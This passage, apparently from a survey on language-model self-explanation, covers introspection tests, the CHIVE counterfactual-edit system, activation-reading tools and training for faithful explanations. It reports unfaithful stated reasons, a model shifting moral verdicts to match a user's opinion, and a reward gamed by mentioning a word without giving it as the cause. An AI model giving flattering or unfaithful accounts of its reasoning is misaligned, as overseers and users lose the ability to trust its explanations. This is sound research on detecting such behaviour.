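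The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed results from direct tests of privileged access. Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it predicted that behaviour better than a second model trained on records of it. But when Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, each model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. Models also estimated their own sampling temperature no better than an outside model that had read the same prompt and text, according to *In-Context Neurofeedback*.

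*Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports more favourable evidence. Models were trained on a fixed set of self-descriptions while their behaviour drifted, and they came to describe their current behaviour better than the fixed descriptions did. Zeng and colleagues also trained models to predict their own behaviour, but found that the resulting improvement didn't consistently depend on access to the model's own decision process. Another survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks in favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

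A fairer version of the swap would give an outside model a long record of GPT-5.2's answers and ask it to explain the next one. If those explanations predicted GPT-5.2's answers as well as its own explanations do, familiarity would be enough to explain the advantage. Researchers could also ask GPT-5.2 what makes people leave their jobs, in a fresh conversation with no particular employee described. If its general opinions predicted its answers as well as its explanations do, then the explanations would contain little information about how it reached any particular answer.

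## Can training or access to activations improve the explanations?

People who read a model's explanation still make most of the wrong predictions they would have made without it, so researchers have looked for better methods than just asking the model. Some train models to answer questions about their own behaviour, and others use tools that translate a model's activations into words. To test either approach, researchers need cases where they already know what caused the output. They can create such cases with the planted-hint test, in which they insert the cause themselves, but real prompts contain many other causes that nobody knows in advance.

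### Finding causes in ordinary conversations

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) that finds causes by experiment. It has four steps:

1. Sample: CHIVE runs the model under study on thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. Screen: Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting that behaviour in a single response.
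3. Investigate: an Opus agent runs about 10 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and another model applies the yes-or-no question to every response.
4. Verify: a judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and CHIVE keeps only the explanations with high scores.

In one conversation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a 50-line animation script. In the script, the function randomNum(max, min) multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else, Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30.

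CHIVE turns experiments like this into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues discard claims that fall in between to limit the effect of chance, since with 30 responses each with and without the edit, the measured change can easily be off by 10 points. The table gives the agent's results for randomNum and the label that a claim about each edit would get.

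| Prompt | Responses with the error | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original (max, min) | 87% | |
| Both renamed (a, b) | 3% | true |
| Only max renamed (a, min) | 17% | true |
| Only min renamed (max, offset) | 7% | true |
| Both renamed (upper, lower) | 57% | discarded |
| Request to look for bugs | 43% | discarded |
| Added comment on what the parameters do | 73% | false |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% | false |

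Gemma usually made its error only when both names were present. Changing either name removed most of the errors, so each name passes the dependence test by itself. For the applicant with a bad postcode and heavy debts, neither reason passed by itself.

The false claims are hard to spot because each of those edits seemed promising enough for the agent to test. Someone might well expect a comment explaining the parameters to prevent the error. The agent also writes a prose explanation, in this case that the two names led Gemma to expect a range between them. Karvonen and colleagues score predictions against only the measured changes, since the prose may be partly wrong or leave out other causes.

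CHIVE also finds stated reasons that fail the dependence test. When a user asked for a short story about two shows from a list of 14, Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its written reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, although its popularity had not changed.

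### Putting activations into words

Karvonen and colleagues used tested claims to check whether three tools that read activations help predict what an edit will do.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. These features are similar to those that Lindsey and colleagues traced. A language model labels each feature based on texts in which the feature is strongly active. The user then sees a list of labels for each token.

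*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural-language autoencoder, which produces a written description of an activation instead of a list. Nobody can grade these descriptions directly, because nobody knows what a given activation encodes. In training, a second copy of the model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and the description is scored by how accurate the reconstruction is (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*).

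Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models called activation oracles to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. They tested an oracle on a model trained to play Taboo by getting the user to guess the word "tree" without using it. The oracle's answers revealed both the game and the secret word. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that such results are hard to interpret, because an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that text.

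In the CHIVE test, a predictor model read a conversation and a claim about an edit, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. It did this once without tools and once with up to five uses of one of the tools. The scores below are for claims about Gemma. Each is the chance that the predictor gave a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

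| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of them made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result for claims about Qwen3-8B, and for Gemma when they allowed more uses of the tools or more tokens per use. They also had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool, but that didn't help either.

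The predictors did use the tools' output. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, but the user hadn't named a streamer. Gemma entered "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. Changing that default stopped Gemma from entering "xqc". With only the conversation, the predictor gave the correct claim a probability of 0.56. The natural-language autoencoder described the activations at "xqc" in terms of famous streamers (xQc is one), and the predictor lowered its estimate to 0.32. In other cases the tools helped, for instance by revealing that Gemma had memorised a wrong explanation of a piece of code. Overall, the natural-language autoencoder made Opus 4.8 more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had one.

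The tools' outputs almost always described both the prompt feature that the edit would change and the behaviour. But when Karvonen and colleagues searched the natural-language autoencoder's output for a statement that the feature caused the behaviour, they found one for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these clues to the predictor's judgement from the conversation raised its score by only 0.001, so they mostly repeated what it could already read there.

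The missing causal statements are less surprising because a contrastive reason requires a comparison with the foil, and these tools describe the activations from a single run. A description could cover everything Gemma represented at the word "max" and still not show whether another name would have changed the answer. The natural-language autoencoder's training doesn't encourage causal statements either, since it rewards only descriptions that let the second model rebuild the activation.

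### What the tools might still be good for

Karvonen and colleagues allowed only tools that read activations, not those that change them, such as activation patching. Editing the prompt would run the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess, and changing the activations would come close to doing so. The result is therefore not evidence against patching. It also doesn't show whether a better tool could find the causal information in the activations alone or would need to trace the model's parameters as well. Nobody knows how high a predictor with read-only access could score, because some effects may be impossible to predict without making the edit.

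The test also uses easier cases in place of the ones where people most want these tools. Anyone who can run Gemma can rename two parameters and see what happens. It is much harder to design an edit that would show whether a model behaved well because it represented the situation as a test but didn't say so. Karvonen and colleagues argue that failure on the easier cases is a bad sign for the harder ones. This is reasonable, but it assumes the two kinds of case are similar enough.

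The same kinds of tools have helped uncover behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. In the Taboo example, the concept "tree" stood out because it was active inside the model but appeared nowhere in the prompt. The causes that CHIVE finds are usually in the prompt already, along with many other details that made no difference. A tool could therefore be good at revealing hidden content but no help in identifying which detail of the prompt mattered.

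Defenders of the tools also say the tools are meant to suggest possible causes for other methods to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined this using four causes that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had discovered with natural-language autoencoders. They gave Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 only a description of each behaviour and asked for five guesses at its cause. The cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts for every behaviour. One of the four was planning ahead in rhyming poems, which Lindsey and colleagues had already reported in 2025, so the models may have known about it. Even so, suggesting a plausible cause seems to be easier than running the experiments that separate it from the other candidates.

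### Training a model on its own experiments

CHIVE's claims can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model its own conversation, followed by a yes-or-no question such as whether its description of randomNum would change if the user renamed the parameters. They then trained the model to give the measured answer. They used about 37,000 claims for Qwen3-8B and 40,000 for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. Opus investigated the small model, so some of that model's improvement might have come from imitating Opus. The large model investigated itself, which rules out that explanation in its case.

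After training, both models were substantially better at predicting the effects of edits in conversations they had not seen. The improvement carried over to conversations from PETRI, a tool that automatically runs models through safety-related scenarios, and to prompts with planted hints, neither of which appeared in training. On the CHIVE claims, the trained models scored about as well as Opus 4.8 did when it read the same conversations.

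The scores on hints combine results that differ widely by question type and model. One set of questions asked for a moral verdict on someone's behaviour after the user had volunteered an opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that its verdict would change if the user removed the opinion. After training, it gave this answer in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. It did worse on multiple-choice questions with hints, where the figures were 83% and 53%. The larger model reported the influence of the user's opinion in only 11% of the cases where it mattered, but never reported an influence that wasn't there.

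A Yes or No answer helps only someone who has already thought of the right edit. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained both models to explain their behaviour in their own words, using the agent's full reports as examples. They tested the explanations by giving them to other models that had to predict the effects of edits. Explanations from the untrained models didn't help. Those from the trained models helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because the explanations confidently described specific edits and results and were often wrong.

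Training on explanations also taught Qwen3-8B to cite the user's opinion as a reason for its moral verdicts almost as often when the opinion hadn't mattered (82% of cases) as when it had (84%). The larger model distinguished the two better, citing the opinion in 31% of cases where it hadn't mattered and 61% where it had. These results may be compatible with the earlier finding by Mayne, Kang and colleagues that explanations from ordinary models do help observers, because most of their questions concerned tidy records, while CHIVE selects odd behaviour and mistakes in open-ended conversations.

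### Other sources of correct answers

Three other training methods differ in what counts as a correct answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) trains a model to write reasoning, before it answers, from which another model can predict its answer to a changed prompt. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a copy of a model to predict the results of experiments on the original. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) inserts a word or an opinion into a prompt and trains the model to mention the insertion in its explanation only if it changed the answer.

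| Method | What supplies the correct answer | What training optimises | How far the gain carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Potts | The model's own answer to a changed prompt | How well another model can predict that answer from the reasoning | To new hints and subjects, but hardly to hints against an answer |
| Li and colleagues | Feature labels, activation patching and removal of part of the prompt | The probability of giving the correct label or result | To new examples, and from single features to whole activations |
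| Cheah and colleagues | Whether the insertion changed the original model's answer | Mentioning the insertion if and only if it did | To new datasets for opinions, hardly at all for single words |

The largest gains came from hints. Hase and Potts measured how often a monitor detected a hint's influence and how often it correctly found none, then scored it by the square root of the product of the two rates. Their training raised this score by about 35 points. In one example, someone had eaten the last donut, which her husband was saving for the morning, and suggested that this was no big deal. Before training, gpt-oss-120b reasoned that the offence was minor and agreed with her. After training, it reasoned that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would normally say so, but would adjust its answer to match her opinion. It still agreed with her, but a reader could now tell that it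 would have answered differently without her opinion.

For more general changes to the question, such as asking about a different entity or asking for the least instead of the most, the gain was only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, even this gain came from answers that had become easier to predict with or without the reasoning, rather than from better reasoning. Training for predictability can therefore succeed by changing the model's answers instead of improving its explanations of them.

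Cheah and colleagues' reward has a different weakness, because it checks only whether the inserted word appears in the explanation. One of their questions asked what Remy, who was in a hurry to give directions, would do next. Inserting the word "tutorially" into the option Llama-3.1-8B had chosen made the model switch to the option of making sure the directions were accurate. After training, the model wrote in its explanation that Remy would not worry about accuracy or about organising the directions "in a tutorially fashion". The explanation earned the full reward, although it contradicted the model's answer and didn't give the word as the reason for that answer.

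Despite this weakness, the training made mentions match actual influence much more closely. For inserted opinions, the correlation between mentions and influence rose from 0.04 to 0.66 in Llama and from 0.06 to 0.61 in Qwen3-8B. On datasets not used in training, it reached 0.69 for Qwen but only 0.25 for Llama. For inserted words, it stayed below 0.1 on such datasets in both models, and learning to disclose one kind of insertion did little to improve disclosure of the other.

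Cheah and colleagues also trained models to answer Yes or No when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. They report that models that learned to do this still gave generic explanations that left out the insertion. Together with the CHIVE results, this suggests that it is easier to teach models to recognise a cause when somebody names it than to name it unprompted.

The gains in most of this work are narrow. Hase and Potts' training raised the monitor's score from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. They also found no transfer between hints and general changes to the question. CHIVE's Yes-or-No training generalised further, probably because its examples covered a much wider range of causes.

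### Reporting a cause or applying a theory

Suppose Gemma, after training of this kind, correctly answers that renaming the parameters would have prevented its error. The answer could come from some internal record of the effect the names had in that run, or from having learned, over thousands of examples, that suggestive names mislead models like itself.

The usual way to tell these apart is to compare the model's predictions about itself with those of a second model trained on the same evidence, as Binder and colleagues did. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using about 24,000 claims each time, and found that neither model had an advantage in predicting itself.

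Li and colleagues compared the same two model families and reached the opposite conclusion. They asked how Qwen3-8B's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if the user removed a hint. A trained copy of Qwen gave exactly the right result 83.4% of the time, while Llama did so 58.1% of the time after the same training. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such advantages may be fragile, or may take more data to appear when the questions are as varied as theirs.

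The advantage in Li and colleagues' experiment may also have a simpler explanation. A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question itself. Its answer will usually match the original's because both models have the same knowledge and make the same mistakes. Llama has different knowledge, so it has to learn which mistakes Qwen makes. Qwen's copy would then be better at predicting the foil without any access to what caused the fact.

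Another of their results also suggests that an explainer's similarity to the model it describes matters more than whether the two are identical. When they trained models to describe the features of Llama-3.1-8B, a copy of that model scored 76.2 out of 100, but the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, which is effectively the same. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The best explainers were the models whose activations most resembled those of Llama-3.1-8B.

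Training can also change the behaviour that the model is learning to explain. Cheah and colleagues took their correct answers from the model as it was before training, and acknowledge that some of their gains may have come from the model's behaviour drifting towards those answers. *Introspective Coupling* examined how closely the training labels have to match the model's current behaviour. When at least 70% of the labels matched, the trained explanations fitted the current model better than the original one. At 60% or less, they fitted neither. This experiment shows how accurate the labels need to be, but not where the model gets its information, because the labels changed along with the behaviour.

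A more decisive test would change the cause of an output without changing the text the model reads. Suppose a language model refuses an applicant who has a bad postcode and heavy debts, either of which would have been enough for a refusal. A researcher reruns the model, patching only the components through which the postcode affects the decision, so the model can still read the postcode correctly. The debts still lead to a refusal, so the text of the conversation is the same in both runs. The researcher asks for the reason each time, keeping the patch in place during the second run. If the model is reporting what caused its decision, it should cite both the postcode and the debts in the first run but only the debts in the second. If it is applying a theory about how it treats such applicants, it should give the same explanation in both.

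A correct theory would be as useful to the applicant as a report, since she could learn from either what has to change. The theory would mislead her if the lender retrained the model to ignore postcodes and the explanations kept citing them.

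## Are a model's outputs based on reasons at all?

Suppose patching shows that an applicant's postcode caused a model to refuse her a loan. Philosophers disagree about whether the postcode was also the model's reason. Some think it can make sense to explain a model's outputs by reasons, much as we explain a loan officer's decisions. Others think the outputs have only causes, and that talk of reasons misleads the people who receive the explanations. A loan officer who gives a reason tells the applicant both what made the difference and what the officer counted against her. An applicant who is given the same explanation by a model may assume that she has learned both.

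### Reasons for a decision and reasons behind it

A high income is a normative reason to approve a loan, but it becomes a loan officer's motivating reason only if she approves the loan in the light of it. A better lending model than the one that used only postcodes might also use income, so that a high income raises the probability of approval. The income would then both favour the decision and cause it, but it may still not be the model's motivating reason.

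*Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a book on the philosophy of language and AI, holds that reasons have content, so a system without content has no reasons. The officer has a belief about the applicant's income, and the belief can be wrong. If the book is right, then to attribute a similar reason to the model, we would have to show that some state inside it is about income, not merely that the state changes when the income does.

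In *Reasons and 'because'*, Freitag distinguishes two uses of "because". An auditor who writes that a loan officer approved a loan because the applicant earns £60,000 may be reporting that one fact led to another. When the officer gives the same explanation herself, according to Freitag, she is expressing the belief she acted on. A language model's "I approved it because she earns £60,000" sounds like the officer's statement, but the dependence test can confirm only that the applicant's income led to the approval, not that the model acted on a belief about it.

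### The case for reason explanations

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, John Zerilli (2022) argues that people need less from an explanation than critics assume. He builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of three ways to predict what something will do. We can apply the laws of physics to its parts, work from its design, or treat it as a rational agent that acts on beliefs and desires. Dennett calls the third the intentional stance. For example, we can often predict a chess computer's next move by assuming that it "wants" to win and "knows" the rules, whereas working out the move from its circuits would be hopeless.

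Officials usually explain their decisions in terms of beliefs and desires. A judge gives a lenient sentence because she wants to rehabilitate the offender and believes he is remorseful, and we can assess that decision without knowing anything about her brain. Zerilli concludes that an explanation of a model's decision is often good enough for assessing it if the explanation has roughly this structure and tracks the model's behaviour. He would require it to predict the model's behaviour at least as well as people's explanations predict people's behaviour.

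An explanation that cites a model's beliefs and goals can be too general to answer a contrastive question. "The model believed she would default, and it wanted to avoid defaults" fits every refusal, so it doesn't tell this applicant what separated her case from an approval. A more specific belief, such as that she had been in her job too briefly, would answer her question. But that explanation would then face the dependence test again, because it would have to predict what happens when only her time in the job changes.

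Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, begin by asking who is responsible when an automated hiring system ranks April, a black woman, last and excludes her, perhaps because of her race and sex. Nobody may be to blame, because no person excluded her. To close this gap, they would often have a person decide, using the system only for recommendations. But if Herbert, the human resources manager, sees only a ranking, he may be responsible for rejecting April without being responsible for discriminating against her, since he doesn't know he is doing so.

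Baum and colleagues think reason explanations help most when the person disagrees with the system's output. Suppose Herbert would have ranked April first. He wants to know why the system ranked her last rather than first, and he needs an answer he can weigh against his own view of her, such as "She has never managed a team", rather than a list of activations. He may also have information the system lacks, such as that she ran a large charity, but he can only combine it with what the system relied on if he knows what that was.

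This is a good argument that Herbert needs reasons, but it doesn't show that the system has any. If the ranking depended on April's postcode and the explanation cited her management experience, Herbert would be weighing something that played no part in the ranking. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues go further and argue that it can be fitting to explain outputs by the systems' own practical reasons. Their premise is that we use AI systems because they work so well for us. But good performance is weak evidence about which reason the system acted on. Most of the CoinRun agents turned out to ignore the coin, even though they had performed well in training.

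### Idealisation or rationalisation?

Many explanation methods fit a simple model to a complex one. A popular example is LIME, which varies the input, records how the output changes and fits a short weighted sum to the results. It might explain a flu diagnosis by listing "sneeze, headache, no fatigue". Critics call such explanations rationalisations, because the simple model computes its answer in a different way from the complex one and sometimes gives a different answer.

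Fleisher (2022) replies in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* that the same is true of idealised models in science. Physicists explain why heating a sealed container raises the pressure by treating gas molecules as points that take up no space. Real molecules do take up space, but we still learn why the pressure rises. On Fleisher's view, an explanation model can likewise give real understanding without perfectly matching the model it explains or using a similar algorithm.

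Whether this defence works for a contrastive reason depends on what the idealisation gets wrong. The size of the molecules makes almost no difference to why the pressure rose rather than staying the same, so ignoring it does no harm. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters 2022) describes a more worrying case, in which a system predicts whether convicts will reoffend, and their age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. The system uses ethnicity, but the explanation model cites age. Because of the correlation, the explanation still predicts many of the outputs, so it partly meets Zerilli's requirement. But changing only a convict's age would not change the prediction. Citing age instead of ethnicity therefore doesn't give a true contrastive reason, even if the explanation is treated as an idealisation.

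### Graff's objections

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects both Zerilli's view and that of Baum and colleagues. He divides philosophical accounts of reason explanations into two families and argues that neither applies to black-box models.

On causal and dispositional accounts, a reason explanation cites states that cause an action or dispose the agent to perform it. A trained model has plenty of such states. Graff objects that it is unclear how they could ground the normative attitudes characteristic of motivating reasons. A loan officer who refuses an applicant for having been in her job only a short time regards that as a point against lending to her. In a model, a short time in the job may subtract 2 from the logit for approval, but subtracting 2 is not the same as regarding the short time as a point against approval.

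A defender could ask what the officer's attitude consists in, if not further dispositions. The officer would give the short employment less weight if she learned that the applicant had moved to a better job in the same field, and she would ignore it if she learned that the date was a typo. A researcher could test a language model for the same patterns. A model that showed them would be harder to dismiss than one that subtracts a fixed amount, but Graff could still reply that responding appropriately to a consideration is not the same as taking it to favour something.

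Even if he is right, the applicant can get a true answer to her contrastive question. "You had been in your job too briefly" can correctly identify what made the difference between refusal and approval. But she can't infer from this answer that the model held her short time in the job against her, or that it would accept a good excuse.

Interpretative accounts require more, because they hold that a reason explanation must show the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective. Whoever gives the explanation must therefore be able to accurately answer further questions about why the decision-maker saw things that way. We also have to assume that the decision-maker has concerns and beliefs we can recognise. If we ask the officer why a short time in the job matters, she can tell us that new employees lose their jobs more often and that the bank wants its money back. An attribution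 method only gives a score for time in the job, which doesn't explain why it matters. The lender's staff could explain that, but they would be giving their own reasons for wanting such a model.

This requirement also excludes some answers that pass the dependence test. Suppose a model refuses an applicant because she applied at three in the morning, and would have approved the same application at noon. The time of day is a causal explanation of the contrast. But on an interpretative account, it isn't a reason unless someone can say how applying at that hour counts in favor of refusing her.

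Language models complicate Graff's second objection because they will answer any number of further questions. But Graff requires the answers to be accurate, and fluent answers can be inaccurate. DeepSeek-R1's counterfactuals about house prices, for example, seem to have been based on the real housing market rather than on its own behaviour. A chain of such answers could be intelligible and still describe how a sensible estate agent would price a house rather than how the model does.

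Graff concludes that we should treat these methods as giving other types of explanation, such as causal ones, since talk of reasons may create false expectations and lead users to rely too much on the explanations. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, gives independent support for the causal reading by arguing that questions about a model's decisions are causal, and that the causal model governing the system determines whether an answer is correct.

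*Justifiability and AI* (2026) argues instead that a good explanation requires motivating reasons, which the usual methods can't provide, whereas a justification requires only normative ones. On this view, we can trust a model we can't explain if good reasons support its outputs. That may satisfy a regulator, but it doesn't answer the refused applicant's question. In a borderline case, a lender could justify either decision, so justifying the refusal wouldn't explain why the model refused her rather than approving her.

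### Neurons as reasons for propositions

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) look for reasons inside the network. By reasons they mean epistemic reasons, which are reasons to believe something, as black clouds are a reason to believe that it will rain. They treat each neuron, a unit that computes one activation, as a reason for or against propositions such as "the image shows a 3", and calculate how strong a reason it is.

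The calculation starts with a set of labelled images, all equally probable. To update on a neuron, we multiply each image's probability by e raised to the neuron's activation on that image, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. If the neuron tends to be more active on images of 3s, the total probability of the 3s goes up. For a proposition A, the strength is

strength = ½ · log [ (p_after(A) / p_after(not A)) / (p_before(A) / p_before(not A)) ]

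The fraction inside the brackets is the factor by which the neuron changes the odds of A against not-A. The ½ scales the result so that a neuron with an activation of 2 on every 3 and −2 on everything else, which multiplies the odds by e⁴, has a strength of 2. Hornischer and Leitgeb give 2.36 as an example of a neuron's strength for "the image shows a 3". If a tenth of the images are 3s, a neuron of that strength would raise the probability of a 3 from 10% to about 93%.

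The strength is contrastive because anything that raises A and not-A by the same factor cancels out, as it did when we subtracted two logits. But the foil here is always "not A", which covers all the other digits together. Suppose a neuron responds to a curve that 3s and 8s share, with an activation of 2 on both and 0 on the other digits. Its strength for "3" is about 0.73, because it is active for 3s and inactive for most other digits. If we use only images of 3s and 8s, the strength is 0. With only 3s and 5s, it is 1. So the neuron can help explain why the network output "3" rather than "5", but not why it output "3" rather than "8". The published formula allows these restrictions, since the researcher chooses the images and starting probabilities.

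Hornischer and Leitgeb ran two experiments to test whether the network uses these reasons. They trained LeNet, a classic image network, to recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, then changed the activations of neurons in one of its hidden layers.

| Experiment | Images | Neurons changed | Success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from a digit | Showing that digit | The 20 that count most strongly against it | Any other digit | 100% for every digit except 1 |
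| Towards a digit | Showing other digits | The 20 that count most strongly for it | That particular digit | About 60% for every digit except 3, 4 and 9 |

In the first experiment, Hornischer and Leitgeb set each activation to the neuron's average minus three times its current value, and in the second they subtracted five times the current value. These are drastic changes to 20 neurons at once, so it isn't surprising that the output usually moved away from the right digit. The second experiment is more informative about contrasts, because the network had to produce one particular foil out of nine. They say this is much harder, and report that the success rates improved when they trained the network to have stronger reasons.

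A reason for a proposition need not be a reason for which the network acted. The strength of a reason depends on how a neuron's activation relates to the correct labels, so a neuron could be excellent evidence of a 3 even if the later layers ignored it. The interventions show that the layer's evidence does affect the output, at least for groups of neurons. Strength is also calculated over the whole set of images. A neuron that usually responds strongly to 3s may have been almost inactive on one badly written 3, in which case it can't explain that output.

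The method also does not show that the network itself treats the evidence as evidence. Hornischer and Leitgeb describe having a reason as a propositional attitude that raises the probability an agent assigns to something. But the researcher calculates the probabilities in their formula from a chosen set of images, and the network need not have any such beliefs. Similarly, a doctor can treat a rash as strong evidence of measles, and can cure the rash by treating the measles, without supposing that the skin has beliefs. Graff could accept all the digit results as causal explanations.

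### People invent reasons too

Perhaps this sets the standard too high, since people are often wrong about their own reasons. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. Since the pairs were identical, nothing about the stockings themselves could explain why someone picked one pair rather than another.

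Peters also reviews choice-blindness experiments, in which Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. The researchers then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch and sincerely explained a choice they hadn't made. Their reasons fit the photograph in front of them, just as the lender's letters fit whichever decision the model had made.

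*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, by Zerilli and colleagues, uses evidence like this to argue that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard. Some designers have set out to imitate human rationalisation. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) quotes a proposal to have systems produce plausible explanations on the spot, on the grounds that people already accept such explanations from one another.

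Peters replies that this overlooks what people do after they state a reason. When a recruiter tells a colleague that she rejected someone for lack of experience, she commits herself to that reason. If she hires an equally inexperienced person the next day, the colleague will call her inconsistent. To avoid such criticism, people tend to make their later decisions fit the reasons they have given, a process philosophers call mindshaping.

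The choice-blindness studies provide some evidence for it. When the researchers asked people to choose between the same faces again, those who had received the wrong photograph kept choosing the face they had defended. In a similar study by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, participants rated a policy statement and then received false feedback about their rating. Many accepted the opposite view as their own, and the change was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

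Peters acknowledges that a commitment can't change the past. If the recruiter rejected the first applicant because of his accent, "lack of experience" is still a false answer when he asks why she rejected him rather than hiring him, though it may become a true answer for the next applicant. The first applicant would be misled about the decision but might still get good advice, because a recruiter who now feels bound by what she said may judge him on his experience next time. Peters's evidence for how reliably people keep such commitments is partly indirect, since he infers it from how seldom they accuse one another of inconsistency.

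### Do models live up to their stated reasons?

Peters was writing about systems in which a separate program explains a black box but can't affect it. A language model's explanation can affect the model's later outputs, because the text stays in its input for the rest of the conversation. Okcu and colleagues found that adding one sentence in favour of a move often changed gpt-oss-20b's choice. The sentence came from the researchers, so the experiment resembles choice blindness, and it suggests that a model's own stated reason could influence later outputs too. But this influence is weaker than commitment, because the model followed the sentence even when it contradicted what the model had been about to do. A person committed to a reason should resist a bare assertion against it.

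Most tests of self-explanations don't measure whether a stated reason regulates a model's later outputs. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, for instance, tested each changed input in a fresh conversation. To test regulation, a researcher could ask for a decision and a reason, present further cases in the same conversation, and compare the model's decisions with those it makes on the same cases when it hasn't given a reason. If a model that has cited lack of experience then treats experience more consistently, the stated reason is regulating its outputs. To check that the model isn't just imitating nearby text, the researcher could insert a reason given by another model and see whether it has the same effect.

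Commitment also involves more than consistency. Muhammad's *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* applies the philosopher Robert Brandom's standard to a short answer from Claude Sonnet. On this standard, someone who gives a reason takes on commitments, can lose the right to them if they conflict, and is bound by how she repairs or withdraws what she said. A person still has these obligations after the conversation ends, but a reason that a model gives one applicant has no effect on its answer to the next unless the system saves the text.

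Training can make the connection last. In the studies by Cheah and colleagues and by Hase and Potts, training may have changed the models' behaviour as well as their explanations. That is a flaw if the aim is to measure how well a model reports its existing reasons. But it resembles the effect that Peters values in people, who become more predictable by acting as they said they would. The difference is that the developers' training program changed the models' behaviour, whereas people change their own to keep their word.

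Peters adds that even a snap judgement can rest on reasons, because an experienced doctor may have turned rules she once thought through into habits. In machine learning, by contrast, he says the structuring causes of an output are largely correlations that the system found for itself. If he is right, explaining the doctor's judgement by her training can point back to someone's reasons, but explaining a model's output that way often can't. Even so, the doctor's training would explain how her habit arose, and her patient might still need to know which symptom made the difference.

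### Reasons without an agent

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies that language models are agents. He argues that moral responsibility requires an agent who can make commitments, which requires thoughts that mean something to the agent and actions it takes as its own. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. Keshet thinks the apparent meaning of a language model's outputs likewise comes from outside the model.

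In his view, random sampling makes an output unpredictable without making anyone its author, even though different answers to the same prompt can look like choices between alternatives. The Gumbel-max example fits this view, since B won one run only because of its noise. But the probabilities may still have been sensitive to considerations before the draw.

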